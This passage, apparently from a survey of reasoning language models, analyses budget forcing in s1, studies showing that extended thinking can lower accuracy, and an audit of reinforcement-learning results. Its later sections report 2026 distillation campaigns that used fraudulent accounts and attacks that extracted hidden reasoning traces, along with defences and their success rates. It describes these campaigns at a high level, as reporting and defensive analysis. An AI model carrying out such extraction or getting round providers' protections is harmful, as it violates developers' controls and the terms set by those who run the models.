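For s1, four extensions raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7% (two more problems out of 30) and the AIME 2025 score by three problems. Scores had leveled off by six extensions, and the team notes that too many can send the model into repetitive loops. The paper's headline scores for s1-32B with budget forcing (56.7%, 93.0% and 59.6%) use four extensions for AIME and fewer for the other two tests. Choosing the best setting for each test after seeing the scores makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice.

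Other words may work about as well as "Wait", the best-known choice. With two extensions, "Wait" scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and extending without a word each scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem. On the science questions, all three words scored 59.6%, and extending without a word scored 55.1%.

Extending s1.1's reasoning once or twice changed neither AIME score but raised the science score by three points, or six questions. Perhaps the model had already learned from R1's traces to do most of the rechecking that "Wait" prompts. Those better traces had raised the AIME 2025 score more than twice as much as forcing the original model to continue did.

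### Where the rising curve came from

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, July 2025) tested the parts of the method separately on AIME 2024. Besides s1, it covered DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B, DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Neither Qwen2.5-Instruct model had been fine-tuned on long traces from a reasoning model, and the smaller one was s1's starting point.

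Wu first lowered the maximum length in steps, from 8,000 tokens to 500 for s1 and from 1,024 to 256 for the smaller Alibaba model. In all four models that could be cut short, accuracy fell with the limit. Plotted from short to long, this gives a rising curve like the one in the s1 paper, even for models that weren't fine-tuned on s1K. Fine-tuning on s1K made the curve much higher.

Extending s1's reasoning had erratic effects. Wu added "Wait" to its traces up to seven times, and the score rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth as the model switched between right and wrong answers on one problem. The score could also stay the same while the solved problem changed. With one "Wait", s1 solved one of two problems, and with two, it solved only the other.

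In repeated runs of the other four models, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time, often just after writing that it would recheck. Two extensions raised accuracy by at most 3.3 points, or three more successes in 90 attempts.

Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested fixing repetition by sampling more randomly or by penalizing repeated words. Wu tried both. More random sampling reduced repetition but lowered accuracy, which fell from 28.3% to 20.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The penalty did little because the models repeated entire responses.

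The study uses only one 30-problem contest, and its cut-offs were not the same for every model. For s1, Wu used published outputs in which the program had inserted the end marker. The other models kept reasoning when Wu tried a similar hint, so Wu changed their instructions to require an immediate answer. The distilled Qwen-32B did not follow even that instruction and was left out of the truncation test. Wu also applied "Wait" to these models by sending back the whole conversation after a finished response, which is more like asking a follow-up question than extending a trace.

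Still, the main finding has a simple explanation that does not depend on those details. Suppose a model needs L_i tokens to reach the right answer to problem *i*, and then keeps that answer. With a limit of B tokens, its accuracy is the share of problems for which L_i is at most B, plus any lucky guesses. That share can only rise as B increases, and it stops rising at the model's normal accuracy. Almost any model that needs more tokens for some problems than for others will produce such a curve. The curve helps in deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter response, but it is not evidence that longer reasoning can raise accuracy above the model's normal level.

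Wu contrasts s1 with R1-Zero, whose reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning as its accuracy rose. Each later point on R1-Zero's curve exceeded the model's earlier best. The contrast is fair about which kind of improvement is worth having, but the two cases differ. R1-Zero's parameters were changing along its curve, so the curve is closer to OpenAI's first chart, on training, than to the second. OpenAI may also have made the second chart by limiting o1's reasoning length, though nobody outside the company can tell. Wu's results therefore weaken the claim that s1 gained from extra reasoning more than they weaken the claim that its curve resembles o1's.

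### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues had extended models' thinking much further in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (June 2025). They tested three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. As thinking lengthened, accuracy first rose and then fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

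The clearest case is the smallest model on GSM8K. It scored 82.2% at its normal length of 385 tokens, 87.3% when repeated use of "Wait" brought the average to 1,100, and 70.3% at about 16,000. On a problem about the profit from a renovated house, the model correctly answered $70,000 after 5,000 tokens of reasoning, but by 12,000 it had changed its answer to a loss of $10,000.

These results are compatible with the small gains in the s1 paper because the amounts of extension differ so much. s1 averaged 7,320 tokens when it reached 57% on AIME 2024, compared with about 7,000 without extension. The GSM8K test extended traces to more than 40 times their normal length, on problems that rarely need extra reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues did not test models as large as s1.

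They explain the rise and fall with a simple probability model. Answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve centred on the correct answer. Let *d* be the distance between the average answer and the centre of the reward, and let S be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The expected reward is then

E = 1/√(2πS) × exp(−d² / 2S).

Greater variance moves some answers closer to the reward, which raises the exponential term, but it also spreads the answers more thinly, which lowers the first term. The derivative of log E with respect to S is −1/(2S) + d²/(2S²), which is zero when S = d².

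For example, if the distance is 3 and the reward variance is 1, the expected reward peaks at 0.081, when S = 9 and the answers have a variance of 8. It is 0.030 with an answer variance of 1 and 0.059 with a variance of 35. If the average answer is close enough to the target that d² is smaller than the reward variance, any spread in the answers lowers the expected reward.

Ghosal and colleagues propose that "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, so the early gains are largely an illusion produced by randomness. They sampled several answers after each extension and calculated their entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH500 it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

 

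Randomness is a weak explanation of the early gains, because a random change to a mathematics answer helps only if it produces the exact number. For randomness alone to raise GSM8K accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, it would have to correct more than a quarter of the wrong answers without changing any of the right ones. More likely, some extensions corrected real mistakes, as in the raspberry example. Randomness explains the later decline better, since changing an answer that is usually right will more often make it wrong. But entropy rose during both the gain and the decline, so it cannot distinguish correction from noise, and the probability model matches the shape of the data without establishing the cause.

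### One long trace or several short ones

Ghosal and colleagues also compared extension with majority voting at the same total number of tokens. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10 points over its normal score, while extension lowered it by about 12. At 385 tokens per attempt, that budget is enough for about 41 attempts. On MATH500, where the same model normally uses about 2,700 tokens per attempt, it is enough for only six.

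The s1 paper had concluded the opposite, that a single long trace uses computation better than voting. But it compared s1-32B with votes among up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model before fine-tuning on s1K, so the gap includes everything s1 gained from training. Ghosal and colleagues used the same reasoning model for both methods, which makes theirs the better test of how to use tokens with an already trained model.

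In another experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues applied parallel methods to s1 itself. A tree search guided by a separate scoring model did better than majority voting or longer single traces, but required running that model too. When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, 12 of the 30 AIME traces exceeded the model's context window, the most text it can handle, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Hariri and colleagues warn against treating these methods as interchangeable uses of one "budget", because they fail in different ways. A model that starts a single trace with a misconception can recover only by revising it. Independent attempts can start differently, but voting needs answers that a program can match, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong. The evidence favours voting over forced extension on mathematics problems, but it doesn't show that voting beats training a model to reason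 longer.

### Learned tokens, images and effort settings

In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) tried to improve the signal to continue by replacing "Wait" with a new token and training only that token's embedding with reinforcement learning. In their main example, the learned token raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 for a fixed word.

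They also measured the effect of "Wait" on AIME more precisely, by sampling 64 responses per problem. With up to three extensions, "Wait" raised the same three distilled models' 2024 scores by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.7 points, and their 2025 scores by less than one point each. The learned token did clearly better than "Wait" only for the 8-billion-parameter model on the 2024 contest, where it gained 5.6 points.

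Ringel and colleagues found that the grading method could reverse the effect of "Wait". When a program accepted only answers in the required format, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a language model also checked the badly formatted answers, "Wait" raised the score from 78.1% to 80.1%. Formatting errors might also account for part of the decline that Ghosal and colleagues measured.

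*UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied budget forcing to images. Its model generates a picture, checks it against the request and edits it over several rounds. If the model stops early, the program removes the stop signal and adds "Let's edit the image". Successive edits matched choosing the best of several independent images, while using 2.5 times less computation. Forcing more rounds helped only after the model was trained on about 12,000 examples of repeated editing. Without that training, the pictures deteriorated quickly and the model could not check them properly.

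Developers of text models have also moved control of reasoning length into training. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers an open recipe for separate effort modes like those of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *E1* uses reinforcement learning to train a relative effort setting, because choosing a number of tokens requires the user to know in advance how hard the problem is. At maximum effort, the model adapts its length to the problem. Both methods are closer to s1's prompts for short or long reasoning than to its practice of appending "Wait".

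*Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by October 2026 most current language models were reasoning models with adjustable effort. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka counts roughly five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

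## Open reinforcement learning and the dispute over hidden reasoning, 2025 to 2026

Distillation requires a teacher that already reasons better than the student. Groups that want to build a new teacher or surpass the existing ones need another source of improvement, and in 2025 many open projects used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An audit found that many small projects had gained less than they reported. Meanwhile, the companies with the strongest models guarded their reasoning traces more closely and accused Chinese competitors of taking them.

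### Attempts to do without a stronger teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own response, and the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each position. Training minimizes the average over tokens of D(π_T, π_S), which measures how far apart the teacher's probabilities π_T and the student's probabilities π_S are. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. But Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that the method still needs a separate and usually more capable teacher.

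In one variant, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the worked solution. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 53.5% on recent mathematics contests before this training and 50.7% after it, while their responses grew 18% longer. Some other settings produced small gains. In one, the average rose to 56.2%, but it reached 55.4% even when the teacher did not see the solution. The students in that setting had practised in Qwen3's quick-answer mode under a teacher in reasoning mode, so they had mostly picked up the teacher's way of reasoning. Showing a model the solution evidently helps less than using a better teacher.

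### The audit of small reinforcement learning projects

DeepScaleR, Open-RS and several other projects applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They were trying distillation followed by reinforcement learning, a combination DeepSeek had left untested. Other projects, such as Oat-Zero, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and used no traces from R1.

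The projects' results were hard to compare because their test conditions differed. DeepSeek averaged results over 64 runs with up to 32,768 tokens per response, while Oat-Zero's figures came from one run with up to 3,000 tokens per response. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of the models under common conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

They first measured how much scores depend on luck. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of tokens. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the widest variation on AIME 2024. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the largest are too big for that. If a model solves problem *i* with probability p_i, independently of the other problems, the standard deviation of its score on *n* problems is

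√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / n.

For 30 problems the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, so 15 points is more likely the difference between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single run cannot show that a model has improved by a few points. Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by √K, and the audit recommends at least ten runs.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random the token choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved one AIME score by up to 8 points.

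In the retests, reinforcement learning on R1's distilled students produced little or no statistically significant improvement, except in DeepScaleR. Reinforcement learning on base Qwen models helped more, but the results often trailed Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions. Hochlehnert and colleagues single out Open-Reasoner-Zero as consistently competitive. Models trained with reinforcement learning also did markedly worse on AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers may have tuned them to the 2024 contest. Supervised fine-tuning gave steadier gains across the tests.

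The audit is strong evidence against many small reported gains, but weaker evidence against reinforcement learning itself. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is far too large to be luck. The fine-tuned models in the audit had also learned mostly from traces by R1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning. Their steadiness therefore reflects the quality of those traces as well as the strength of fine-tuning as a method.

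### How much of the recipe is public

Published methods have improved since. Li and colleagues list several changes in DAPO, a 2025 refinement of the group-based algorithm DeepSeek used. One change, dynamic sampling, skips problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Testing has also become more careful. Li and colleagues used four contests, including AIME 2026, with eight attempts per problem.

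The small projects all began with weights from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a better test of whether outsiders can carry out the whole process, because the institute published the data and code along with the model. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 1.4 million chip-hours, compared with 7 for s1's fine-tuning. Even so, its developers used distillation, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy.

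Few other developers publish as much. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. He counts OLMo as open source and DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the full data recipe. A group that downloads one of these models can train it further, but cannot check how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from another company's model.

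### Summaries and spoiled traces

OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning traces from the start, while s1 depended on Google showing Gemini's traces. According to CNAS, many US developers were hiding their models' traces by mid-2026 to keep competitors from training on them.

A second kind of defence leaves the traces visible but makes them worse training material. The developer can slightly change the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token, so that the answer stays good but a student learns less from the text. The developer can also edit the trace after the model has written it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% this way in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*.

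Such results depend on how the student trains. *The Distillation Game* compares passive students, which train on the spoiled text as given, with students that adapt to the defence. On two sets of mathematics problems, the adaptive students recovered much more of the teacher's ability than the passive ones did. Defences that need a lot of computation also lost much of their advantage over one that needs little. A company trying to copy a model would presumably adapt, so tests with adaptive students are more relevant.

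Researchers have also found that hiding traces is an incomplete barrier, since models can sometimes reveal reasoning that their developers meant to keep private.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other leading laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo also mentioned Chinese university laboratories.

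Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, vision |
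| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it linked the traffic to the three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot inspect this evidence, which is fairly specific about who sent the requests but much less so about what the companies did with the responses.

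In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026). They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and state that DeepSeek used it in training both V3 and R1.

DeepSeek's R1 paper had attributed the OpenAI-written answers in V3's training data to ordinary web pages. The two accounts conflict over where some of the data came from, but training V3 on copied text would not rule out large gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

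The claim about Alibaba also matters for the university projects, because s1, LIMO and many others started from Qwen2.5. If Alibaba had trained that model on American models' outputs, some of the ability that 1,000 examples seemed to activate would have come from those outputs. But the agencies say the campaigns date from at least late 2024, and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so the accusation may concern only later Qwen models.

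OpenAI made its next detailed accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI stresses that nobody broke its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

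OpenAI's count of 16,000 requests covers attempts and does not show how many succeeded. The number is still large enough to matter, since Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos each used only about 17,000 training examples.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it did not know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment when it published Johnson's article. OpenAI's attribution has less public support than the one Anthropic made in February, because Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it had.

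### What a student gains from exact traces

Hiding a model's reasoning traces would achieve little if summaries taught a student model as much as the full traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, tested whether they do. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the exact traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

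The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, as given in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The largest reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Budget | Reinforcement learning | Summaries (%) | Exact traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | largest | before | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | largest | after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
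| ExploitBench | about 16,000 tokens | after | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | largest | before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | largest | after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces led by 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning, but with a small budget it fell behind on ExploitBench. Perhaps it had learned to reason for so long that a 16,000-token limit often stopped it before it answered, as happened when researchers cut s1's reasoning short.

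OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits how much ability transfers, and that even traces from permitted defensive work can teach more widely useful skills. The first conclusion holds for this student at large budgets. But the student trained on summaries rose from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro during a light round of reinforcement learning. A competitor that can run its own reinforcement learning may therefore lose only part of the benefit if it gets summaries instead of traces.

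OpenAI's newer defences are much harder to get past in its own tests. Attacks aimed at reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Anthropic announced in October that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100, or more.

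Measures to protect hidden reasoning also burden ordinary developers. If an application edits an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's newer models discard the reasoning that followed and must redo it, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic charges for requests that its filters block, though it puts wrongful blocks at under 0.1%.

OpenAI also revised its usage policies on 20 November to forbid using its models to write training tasks, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's own. Guha and colleagues had used a GPT model to verify answers in some of their OpenThoughts experiments. Whether a small academic model counts as a replacement is open to interpretation, but research groups now have more reason to choose an open-weight teacher.

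### How much copying explains

Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to defend US export controls on advanced chips, arguing that if the advances came from copying, they don't show that Chinese companies have innovated around the controls. OpenAI also supports stricter controls. Both companies compete with the ones they accuse, which is a reason to examine closely any inference from detected traffic to the strength of the resulting models.

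CNAS makes the fullest case for that step. It argues that successful companies in a highly competitive market would not run such large campaigns unless the campaigns were worthwhile. It also cites remarks by Chinese researchers about reliance on shortcuts, limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI that found gains on specific benchmarks, and China's less developed industry for expert-written training data. These are decent reasons to think that copying helps, but they don't show how much, since a company might reasonably copy even to save a modest amount of time.

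CNAS's argument from volume is weaker than it looks. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a Harvard lecturer and Allen Institute researcher, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even divided among three companies, this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by "orders of magnitude". Epoch AI put that data at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data. But the division was very unequal, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

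Token counts can also understate the value of copying. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a short grade can steer training on a long response. This grading also avoids the usual limit on imitation, because the student model generates its own answers and the stronger model only grades them.

Sceptics point to the work the accused companies had to do themselves. LIMO's examples helped an older Qwen model far less than Qwen2.5, so traces are of limited use without strong pretraining. DeepSeek's control run on a small Alibaba model from before o1 also suggests that reinforcement learning works without leaked traces. This evidence makes it unlikely that copying explains everything, but it comes mostly from 2024 and 2025 and from mathematics, while the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026 mainly targeted coding and tool use.

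Lambert takes a position between these in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Developers sometimes use a stronger model to transfer a specific skill, such as mathematics, and sometimes as a general source of data, preferences and checks throughout training. Many of these uses involve several stages, which obscure how much the original model contributed. Suppose a company uses a GPT model to write a first batch of data, trains a small model on it, and then uses the small model to process a much larger dataset. The GPT model influenced everything that followed, but counting its tokens would not measure that influence. Lambert's account seems the most accurate description of how laboratories now work, and it implies that a single percentage for "how much was copied" would not mean very much.

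### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models remain a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Mozilla's September report finds a similar lag with a different method, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks models can complete. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind. The longest tasks closed models can complete have been doubling in length every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

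A three-month lag is short enough to suggest copying, but one would also expect it if several capable companies used similar published methods and some had fewer chips. The difference between Kimi and Ergo is just as ambiguous. Amazon is not among the companies the US agencies accused, and its model is further behind. Moonshot may have gained from copying, or it may have trained a better model without it.

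CNAS observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones on programming and technical reasoning and lag more on abstract puzzles. This could be because technical skills are easier to copy, or because companies with limited computing power concentrate on the most valuable skills. CNAS accepts that outside analysts cannot tell these explanations apart. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the copied data, but analysts have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and CNAS puts the cost of such training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars.
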